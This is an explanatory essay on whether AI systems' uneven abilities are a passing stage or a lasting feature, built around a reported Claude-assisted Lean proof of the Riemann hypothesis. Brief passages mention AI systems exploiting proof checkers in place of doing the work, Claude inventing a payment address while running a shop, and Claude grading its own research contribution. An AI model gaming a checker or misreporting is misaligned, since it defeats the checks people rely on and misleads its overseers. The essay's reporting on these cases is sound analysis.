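# Whether the uneven abilities of AI systems are a passing stage or a lasting feature

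## What jaggedness is and what the dispute is about

Jaggedness is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that does not match how hard people find those tasks. Today's AI systems, for example, can solve a research problem in mathematics but still make mistakes on things that most people find easy. Some researchers think this pattern is a stage in AI development that will largely pass (the transient view). Others expect machine intelligence to stay uneven by human standards, for decades or always (the lasting view).

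The argument reached a wide public in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Under the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be. Two days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X, as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Superintelligence loosely means a machine intellect well beyond the best human minds, and the singularity is a hypothetical future in which such machines far surpass human abilities. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about the hypothesis,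 named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that machines still cannot drive fully on their own, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026).

In this exchange, Musk judged the machines by the best thing they had done, while LeCun judged them by what they still cannot do. They were not disputing a fact, since LeCun did not question the proof and Musk did not claim that cars can drive themselves everywhere. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, describes the same split among observers generally. People who look at peak performance see fast progress because the peak keeps rising, while people who look at the worst performance see slow progress because every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks. Musk and LeCun also used different human baselines,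 the human performance against which a machine is compared. Musk compared the machine with the mathematicians who had failed at the problem for 167 years, and LeCun used a teenager with a learner's permit.

### How solid the proof is

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of an ordinary written proof. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

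A Lean check is not enough by itself when an AI system wrote the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the announcement, gives two reasons for doubt: Lean has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through, and AI systems sometimes exploit a checker instead of doing the work. The post sets out four tests that would settle whether such a proof is valid. On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof had passed all four, and declared "full confidence" in it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis; dozens of people compiled the code without errors; two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is that statement; and several separate checkers accepted the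 proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems rested on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Within a week Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had cut the code to about 76,000 lines in its most compact form, and according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that version passed too. The same article clears up a figure that many newspapers printed: Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking about a written proof of more than 250,000 pages. (The number outlived the correction. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still carried it on 4 December.)

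So the proof is correct to about as high a standard as mathematics has, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected the road to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution and had not decided, as of early December, whether to pay.

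Claude also did not work alone. By Alpöge's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, though the model seems to have done the hardest part.

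### Where the word comes from

Ethan Mollick, who studies management at the Wharton School, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors, including the study's first author, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, invented the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. It described how AI did some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how difficult the work seemed to people. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy then popularised the idea as "jagged intelligence", and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence", a play on artificial general intelligence. The change from "frontier" to "intelligence" shifted the meaning a little, from a fact about which jobs a tool can do to a claim about the kind of mind it has. The strong form of the view that jaggedness will last is also about minds.

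*Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, by Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the clearest picture of the original idea. It describes one line through tasks that seem about equally hard to people, and another marking the limit of what an AI system can do. Some of the tasks fall well inside the limit, some sit on it, and some lie outside.

Toner's examples come from earlier models, so they show what jaggedness looks like but not how jagged models are now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and their contemporaries answered around half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions that can't be answered with a web search. The same models struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another case, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff. Claude chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers, which Toner finds very impressive.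 But it also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and gave customers a made-up payment address.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts missing or upcoming pieces of very large amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. To predict well, the model must learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else, all from what people happen to have recorded.

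A later training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the right answer. The marking must be automatic because the method needs an enormous number of attempts. Mathematics and programming suit it well because a program can compare a number with the known answer, run code against tests, or check a proof in Lean. Toner credits this method with the rapid progress in both fields. She contrasts them with business strategy, where nobody can tell for years what worked, and with arranging a child's summer camps, which takes no great intellect but offers no obvious signal to train on.

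A model's weights normally don't change after release, so if a user corrects it on Monday, it will tend to repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless its input includes the correction. One Useful Thing lists this inability to learn permanently among the major sources of jaggedness.

During a task, a model can use only its weights and what fits into its context window, the limited amount of text and other input it can take in at once. Developers work around this limit with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, but a person or program still has to supply the right material. That is simple for a software project, which already consists of text. Toner's counterexample is a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown and has to know how to use the university's various awkward portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to email or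 ring when something doesn't work. None of this takes exceptional intellect, but hardly any of it exists in a form that one could paste into a context window.

### Catching up, evening out, growing alike

People who ask whether jaggedness will go away may mean any of three things. Catching up means every ability of an AI system reaches the human level. Evening out means the spread between the system's best and worst abilities shrinks. Researchers can measure this spread with a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks after converting each score to human standard deviations. Growing alike means the system comes to succeed and fail on the same items as people, or through similar internal processes.

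Whether a system has caught up with people and whether its abilities have evened out are separate questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system's capability profile, meaning its level on each of a stated list of abilities, covers only proving theorems and planning events, each scored in points above or below a skilled person. The system now scores plus 40 on theorems and minus 20 on events, a spread of 60. If in some years it scores plus 150 and plus 10, it has caught up on both, but the spread has grown to 140. If theorems instead stay at plus 40 and events rise to minus 5, the profile has evened out somewhat, to a spread of 45, but the system still plans events worse than a skilled person does.

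The first of these futures has advocates. Mollick describes a widely shared drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which AI ability outgrows the roughly fixed range of human ability. AI stays relatively bad at some things but is still better at them than any human. Coey reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He reasons that if AI abilities are very uneven, the average ability will be far above human level by the time the worst one reaches it. He also wrote in May 2026 that the gap between the best and worst abilities was still growing, and that the worst were well below human level. If he is right, AI was catching up with people in some areas while becoming more uneven overall.

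Whether AI systems are growing more like people depends on which questions they get wrong, and overall scores don't show that. Two candidates who each answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly may miss the same ten or a completely different ten. A machine could therefore match people on every ability in the profile and still make mistakes that no person would make. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to expect something like this. Mint reports that he worried about AI a thousand times more capable than humans in all areas, and that he attributed the Riemann proof to an "alien mind that we don't understand". Conversely, a weak system that solved only the problems people find easiest would resemble a human beginner without having caught up with any expert. It would not be jagged under the definition used here, because jaggedness is a mismatch with what people find difficult, not overall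 weakness.

Toner sketches several ways the frontier could change: the spikes could sharpen, the whole frontier could expand evenly, or the hollows could fill. If the spikes sharpen and the hollows do not change, the machine neither catches up nor evens out. If the whole frontier expands evenly, the spread stays the same but the weakest abilities eventually pass a fixed human level, which is roughly what Pueyo draws. Only filling the hollows makes the profile more even, and if they fill far enough, the machine also catches up. The sketch cannot show growing alike, because it plots how well a machine performs, not which mistakes it makes.

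Until an AI system is good enough, its uneven abilities matter because they create bottlenecks. Mollick cites a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but the process still needed a human expert. Unevenness may also matter after a system is good enough. Coey worries that our institutions are used to people, whose strengths and weaknesses they roughly know how to handle, and he gives the example of a system that explains bioweapons well but judges moral intent badly.

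### How long is a passing stage?

Calling the unevenness "transient" means little without a time scale. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that a superintelligent system could be a year to 18 months away, while granting that current models still struggled with fairly simple things, NDTV reported. Toner argues that the unevenness may well continue, and that this is consistent with AI overtaking people at most or all things in the long run. She compares it to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature must even out in the end, but for a long time the box is full of hot and cold swirls, and from inside one it would be hard to tell where things were heading. She advises spending less effort on the end state and more on the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them.

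The lasting view therefore needs to be split into a moderate form, in which machine intelligence stays uneven for the coming decades, and a strong form, in which it stays uneven forever. Someone who expects the last weak spots to disappear in 2090 technically holds the transient view, but agrees with the moderate lasting view about nearly everything that people now working will live to see. The moderate form is a forecast that events could refute within a working lifetime. The strong form needs an argument of principle for why minds built and trained as machines are could never develop a human pattern of abilities, however long people worked on them. Slow progress on the weak spots supports the moderate form, but on its own it does very little to support the strong one, because the weak spots could still disappear eventually.

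## The case that jaggedness is a passing stage

Toner doubts the transient view but says that plenty of the people she talks to hold it. Their reasons differ, and some would show only that machines will catch up with people, which could happen while machines remain very uneven. To refute even the moderate lasting view, an argument must also show that the unevenness will fade within a few decades.

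### Human ability stays put while machine ability rises

The simplest version of this view is a drawing by Tomas Pueyo, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes stage by stage. A blue circle represents everything people can do, and a small, irregular pink blob inside it represents AI as "a fun toy". The blob grows and develops spikes, some of which reach beyond the circle while parts of the circle stay blue. In the last stage, the pink covers the whole circle and extends far past it.

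The argument assumes that human ability is roughly fixed and that every machine ability keeps rising. For machines to catch up everywhere, though, their weakest abilities must keep rising at a decent rate, and the drawing gives no reason to expect that. Suppose a machine trails people by 40 points on some task. If it gains at least 5 points every year, it catches up within eight years. But if it gains 10 points this year, 5 the next, 2.5 the year after and so on, it improves forever without ever gaining more than 20 points in total.

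Supporters can point to how much faster AI systems now master new benchmarks. According to a talk at MIT, CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, machines took until 2015 to reach the human baseline on benchmarks from 1998, and they have taken less and less time on newer ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models now master tests within months that were designed to stay hard for years.

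The data scientist Colin Fraser thinks Pueyo drew the wrong shape. In Fraser's version, AI is a star whose spikes get longer as models improve, but the gaps between them stay deep, so AI never covers some parts of the human circle. One Useful Thing takes this possibility seriously and cites a group of scientists who tried to map AI's abilities and found rapid progress in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory.

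The benchmark record is also a biased sample. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, confirm that AI systems passed expert baselines on a growing number of tasks between 2023 and 2026, but the tasks they count are bounded, well specified and easy to evaluate. The mathematician Terence Tao makes the related point that cognitive tasks differ in an enormous number of ways, far more than Pueyo's flat drawing can show. He writes that AI tools now beat human experts in many of these directions, but that those directions are still very sparse.

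The best reply is that AI has overcome severe weaknesses before. One Useful Thing notes that hard mathematics was famously beyond AI until recently, and that AI then improved at it rapidly. Toner counts gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, among AI's successes. But computers can check answers in mathematics, so this progress is weak evidence about abilities that are harder to assess.

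### Weak spots attract investment

Companies' motives may explain why the weakest abilities should improve, which Pueyo's argument does not. The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that progress in electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a "reverse salient", after the military term for a place where a front line sags backwards. Mollick applies the idea to AI. A system works only as well as its worst component, so if a job needs five abilities and the machine has four, improving those four gains almost nothing. Adding the fifth makes the whole job possible, so companies will assign their researchers to it. Progress then comes in sudden jumps, and a weakness can look permanent until shortly before it disappears.

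Mollick's main example is slide-making. For over a year, models had been able to turn a pile of sources into a sensible summary, which is the intellectually demanding part of preparing a presentation. But image models were too poor to draw a slide, so the AI companies had their language models write code that assembled one. These slides improved a lot but were still a little dull. Then in late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator directed by a language model, and Google's NotebookLM application began to draw each slide as a single picture, in whatever style the user wanted. Because the summaries were already good enough, better drawing was enough to make them useful for presentations.

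Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a similar problem inside the company. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, engineers could not review it fast enough, and review became the new bottleneck. As a partial fix, Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

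But companies fix the weaknesses that block something they want, and these are often not the models' worst ones. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company believes it could make its models better at mathematical research but has chosen to concentrate on automating AI research and alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He adds that to matter in the real world, AI doesn't need to match every human ability and "just needs to surpass enough of them". A weakness could therefore last indefinitely if it costs nobody any money, or if a company can cheaply work around it, for example by leaving that part of the work to a person.

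Mollick himself does not conclude that jaggedness will go away. He writes that each sudden advance so far has left more places where AI needs people. He also distinguishes weak abilities from bottlenecks that a better model would not remove, such as the months patients must spend in a clinical trial.

Supporters of the argument can answer that companies have a strong financial incentive to fix the best-known weak spots. Mollick suggests that the next bottleneck to be solved could be memory, real-time learning or action in the physical world, and each of these keeps AI systems from doing an enormous amount of paid work. The incentive doesn't guarantee that a fix is possible, though, and Mollick allows that memory may turn out to be harder than researchers expect.

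### Scale brings general skill

AI systems have far too many weak spots to repair one at a time, but according to the argument from scale, nobody will have to. A larger model trained on broader data improves at nearly everything at once, including tasks it wasn't trained for, because different tasks draw on the same underlying skills.

The best-known version of this view is a chart that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew in 2024 for his essay series *Situational Awareness*. As Toner describes it, the chart plots the growth of computing power and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student. A straight line then continues up to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?" Toner says the vertical axis is her least favourite of all time and calls the chart the epitome of an anti-jagged view.

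Her complaint about the axis is central to the dispute. A smart high-school student who can solve quadratic equations can also read a bus timetable, remember yesterday's lesson and notice a trick question. Placing GPT-4 at the same level suggests that it has these other abilities too. In people, such abilities do tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that those who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others. The argument from scale depends on something similar being true of machines.

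Aschenbrenner has predicted the overall height of the line well so far. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about four minutes. At the same success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours a year after that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based that judgement on its own measurements. It hopes to have an automated researcher, the label at the top of Aschenbrenner's line, by March 2028.

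AI models have become more capable, but their skills still don't go together the way people's do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. A model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle with the same question in different words. Even Pachocki, who credits progress over the years mainly to computing power, concedes that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than the rest. This suggests that larger models improve at many things, but at different rates.

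Anthropic answers that models have gained skills that once seemed out of reach. Models used to be unable to explain why a joke is funny, work out what another person believes, or solve linguistic riddles, and then they became good at all three. These examples are better evidence for transfer than mathematics is, because it's hard to see how a program could mark an explanation of a joke. The company also says that every ability it can measure, including fuzzier ones such as code quality, has followed the same rising curve. But if some abilities lag because nobody can measure them well, they will be missing from Anthropic's curves too.

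### AI will do the research that removes its own weaknesses

Many people who grant all these objections still expect jaggedness to disappear, because they expect AI to take over AI research. Toner says the standard reply to any list of AI's failings is that once AI can do the research, it can work on whatever it is bad at. This argument holds only if AI can run the whole research cycle, its weaknesses are the kind of problem research can solve, and someone directs the research at them.

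Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In one standard exercise, the model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

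Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which asks how well a strong model can learn when a weaker one supervises it. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

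The broadest figure comes from an index Anthropic published in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on the scale the index uses, which was devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

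The index calls for caution because Claude was grading its own contribution. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had separate copies of Claude assign the grades.

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI research as a whole is moving. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects this is too high. The research group METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and also warned, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that staff find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns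 as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

A 52-fold gain on one task is compatible with less than a doubling overall. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If half the work goes 52 times faster, the total speed-up is 1.96, and making that half infinitely fast would raise it only to 2. This is an illustration, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and hold back further progress.

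This creates a problem for the argument, because jaggedness affects AI research too. People at Anthropic are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, but very little of their output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system would already need good judgement about AI research to repair its own judgement without help.

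One of Anthropic's two replies is that brilliant ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people supply the judgement to set the direction, which is only 5% of the work, and AI does the other 95% almost instantly, the work as a whole would still go about 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

The other reply is that judgement itself is improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models'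 suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend is encouraging for supporters of the argument, but the models' suggestions were still well short of a good researcher's sound decisions.

It's also doubtful that research can fix every weakness. Toner describes a senior scientist with 40 or 50 years in the laboratory who could advise her husband, a chemist, over a video call. This is a purely cognitive task by the usual definition, because it can be done remotely, but she finds it hard to imagine an AI doing it well without those years of tinkering. Automated researchers might find a substitute for that experience, but the figures above don't show that they will.

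Estimates suggest the loop could close soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Clark helps run one of the companies concerned, and his forecast depends partly on choices those companies have not yet made. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident involving its own agents, and Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

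### Unevenness shows that parts are missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, treats jaggedness as a defect with identifiable causes. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named three things that today's systems lack (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The first is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release. The second is long-term planning, because current systems can plan over short periods but cannot plan over years the way people do. The third, and perhaps the biggest, is consistency. A system that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad may still get simple sums wrong when the wording changes. He said a real general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness".

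That last sentence could be a definition or a factual claim. It is safe as a definition, because it says only that Hassabis won't call a system generally intelligent until the jaggedness has gone. But that doesn't show that anyone will ever build such a system. The argument also depends on the factual claim that the unevenness comes from a few missing parts and will go away once engineers add them.

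Adding continual learning could plausibly improve many weak abilities at once. A model that can't remember what it learned last week will do badly at anything that takes weeks to learn, so this one gap causes failures in thousands of different jobs. A system that learned from its mistakes could also correct weaknesses nobody had anticipated. Much the same is true of planning.

A system is consistent if it does equally well on questions that people find equally hard, so saying that it lacks consistency is close to saying that it is jagged. Consistency therefore can't be added directly, as a long-term memory could be. Either it will follow from other improvements, such as learning and planning, or it needs an explanation that Hassabis's list doesn't contain. A supporter could reply that continual learning would deal with this too, since a system that gets an easy question wrong could be corrected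 once and stay corrected. That might work for errors that users notice, but it would work less well if new phrasings kept bringing out new errors.

### What each argument would establish

The five arguments support different conclusions, even if their premises are true.

| Argument | Catching up | Evening out | Growing alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human level | Yes, if the weakest abilities keep rising | No | No |
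| Investment in weak spots | For abilities that block valuable work | For the same abilities | No |
| General skill from scale | Yes | If skills come bundled, as in people | Partly |
| Automated AI research | Yes, if research can fix the weaknesses | Only if it concentrates on them | No |
| Missing parts | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes | Partly |

Pueyo makes the most modest claim, but the argument is incomplete because Pueyo assumes that the weakest abilities will rise. The other four arguments give reasons why they might. Only one of those four needs to be right, so an objection to any one of them weakens the prediction that machines will catch up only somewhat.

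It is harder to argue that abilities will even out. Investment narrows the spread only while companies put more into the weak abilities than into the strong ones, and Pachocki's account of OpenAI's priorities shows how easily a company may prefer to improve a strength further. Automated research would likewise have to favor the weak abilities, but a system already good at AI research could spend its first years getting better at that. Hassabis's argument supports evening out most directly, because the parts he wants to add would help most where today's systems are worst.

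The five arguments give the least support to the idea that machines will grow more like people. If skills came bundled in machines as they do in people, machines would succeed in a more human order, with easy things coming before hard ones. A consistent system would also stop making many of the mistakes that now look strange to us. But neither argument gives a reason to expect that the remaining mistakes would be the ones people make, or that machines would reach their answers as people do. Someone could accept all of them and still expect machine minds to be very unlike ours, as Pachocki seems to. He expects machines to surpass people on more and more abilities, and he writes that their intelligence "is not directly comparable to human intelligence".

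## The case that machine minds will stay unlike ours

Pachocki writes that machine intelligence "comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence", so nobody can assume that it will follow human principles or generalise from them as people do. Nearly every argument that jaggedness will last starts from this difference, but some supporters stress what training rewards, others the machinery itself, and others the data and feedback that developers happen to have. How long jaggedness would last depends on which of these causes it. A company can add training data within weeks, but changing what training rewards is harder, and replacing computer chips with neurons is not a near-term option.

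### A large space of possible minds

Writing in 1984 about "the space of possible minds", the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the many ways in which systems can resemble and differ from one another. He thought it fruitless to ask whether a machine has a mind, as if there were a single line to cross.

Karpathy uses much the same picture in *The space of minds*. The space is large, and animals, including people, occupy a single point or at most a small cloud in it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) compare minds by how familiar they are to us. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, but even an octopus has a body and must find food and a mate. An AI system has no such needs, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it the strangest intelligence people have yet encountered.

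The size of the space of possible minds shows only that machines could be very unlike us, because developers don't choose from that space at random. They compare their models with people and sell them to customers who want human work done, and both practices push the models to become more like us. The view that AI abilities will stay uneven needs to explain why machines would remain unlike us despite this pressure.

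### What a failure costs

Karpathy attributes the difference between animal and machine minds to optimisation pressure, meaning whatever evolution or training rewards and punishes. Animals evolved in a dangerous world full of rivals. An animal has to find food, escape predators and tell friends from enemies, and failing at any of these means death. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks, and companies test versions on large numbers of users and keep the ones that people come back to. Nothing in this process makes a single failure fatal. Karpathy's example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which language models were notoriously bad at but were penalised very little for getting wrong.

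Training for a high average score could make models more uneven than animals, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose one creature scores 10 at finding food and 0 at escaping predators, while another scores 5 at both. If the scores are added, as in an average over test questions, the two creatures are equally good. If the scores are multiplied, which is roughly how survival works, the first creature gets 0 and the second gets 25. Evolution therefore keeps acting on an animal's worst ability, while training can raise a model's total by improving whatever is easiest.

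The contrast exaggerates how well-rounded animals are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many species are very good at a few things and poor at many others, and that people easily learn to speak but struggle with abstract logic and have very little working memory. Natural selection acted only on how well our ancestors did the tasks they faced. Karpathy's argument gives a good reason to expect that a machine trained on a different list of tasks will do unevenly on ours, even if, as critics may object, we call machines uneven only because we score them on our own list.

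Commercial pressure could also become more like the pressure to survive. A chatbot that miscounts letters costs its maker nothing, but an AI agent that runs a firm's accounts could lose its maker the contract over one bad mistake. However, a company can often work around a weak spot cheaply, which a slow gazelle can't do.

Karpathy leaves open whether the difference will last. He lists other differences, such as chips instead of brain tissue and a different learning algorithm, but thinks the objective matters most because it determines what long training produces. If he is right, more training of the same kind will make machines less like us, but a different objective could reverse that.

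In an earlier essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) puts more weight on the starting point. He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn that from nothing so quickly, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining on internet documents as a poor substitute. Karpathy calls the result a "ghost", a kind of statistical distillation of what people have written. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might drift further away and end up "permanently different". In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says developers can make models a bit more animal-like over time and should be doing so. He therefore treats the strong form of the lasting view as a real possibility but doesn't assert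 it.

### Different machinery, different mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel come closer to asserting that machine minds will stay unlike ours. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider notes that in some respects today's chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to behave like a normal person. AI could therefore overtake us without first becoming like us, and anyone who waits for human-like AI as a warning sign may get no warning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" instead, and mention that many autistic people find the idea of the savant deeply problematic.

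They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that there are far too many possible goals and environments for a single scale to rank all minds fairly. They also argue that AI systems differ from people in their architecture, environment and goals, and that a system that gets its results by different methods should fail in different places. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to make a system fail. They conclude that machines will probably keep a strange mix of abilities, and that people will probably keep outperforming them at some things for as long as the two architectures differ.

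The claim that intelligence has no single scale doesn't show that people will stay ahead of machines in some abilities. If no weighting of abilities is the right one, nobody can say whether a brilliant mathematician who can't cook is more intelligent than a brilliant cook who can't do arithmetic. But a machine that was better than people at everything would come out ahead under any weighting.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the inference that different methods lead to different failures. A pocket calculator multiplies with binary circuits, while a schoolchild writes digits in columns and carries. They agree on every sum the child gets right, but the child makes errors by forgetting to carry and the calculator by running out of digits. Different methods are good evidence that two systems will make different mistakes, but not of which system will make more. They give us reason to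 doubt that machine minds will grow to resemble ours, but little reason to doubt that machines will catch up with us in ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI with convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, such as flight, through different structures that work better or worse in different conditions. This comparison can support either side, as the eye shows. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot that octopuses don't have. The difference in construction leads to a difference in flaws, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, but both groups see well, and people hardly ever notice their blind spot.

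A supporter could make a stronger case by arguing that, with limited resources, each kind of mind will get furthest at the tasks that are easiest for it. For computers these include absorbing vast amounts of text, and for people they include picking up a wet glass. Differences can also last in tasks that have no perfect score. Any two methods that multiply perfectly give the same answers, but there is no perfect way to run a company, so differences in how the two kinds of mind work can keep affecting the results however good both become.

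That is a fair reason to doubt that abilities will ever even out completely, but a weaker reason to think that the machine's worst abilities will stay below ours, because developers with enough resources can also build the abilities that require the most. If a computer can simulate a brain, as many researchers assume, a machine's architecture may increase the resources an ability requires, but it doesn't rule the ability out in principle. The strong form would then be true only if nobody ever thought those abilities were worth the resources.

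### Where feedback and data run out

Toner expects AI's abilities to stay uneven because of the supply of training signal and the settings in which people use AI. Two of her reasons explain why AI writes code better than it manages research grants. A computer can check code, and a software project already exists as text. She adds that even if somebody built a model that could handle Georgetown's grant portals, they would probably have to start again for the next job of that kind.

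Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a text that he had a language model write from one of his talks, offers a rough formula for where models become unusually good:

spike in ability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

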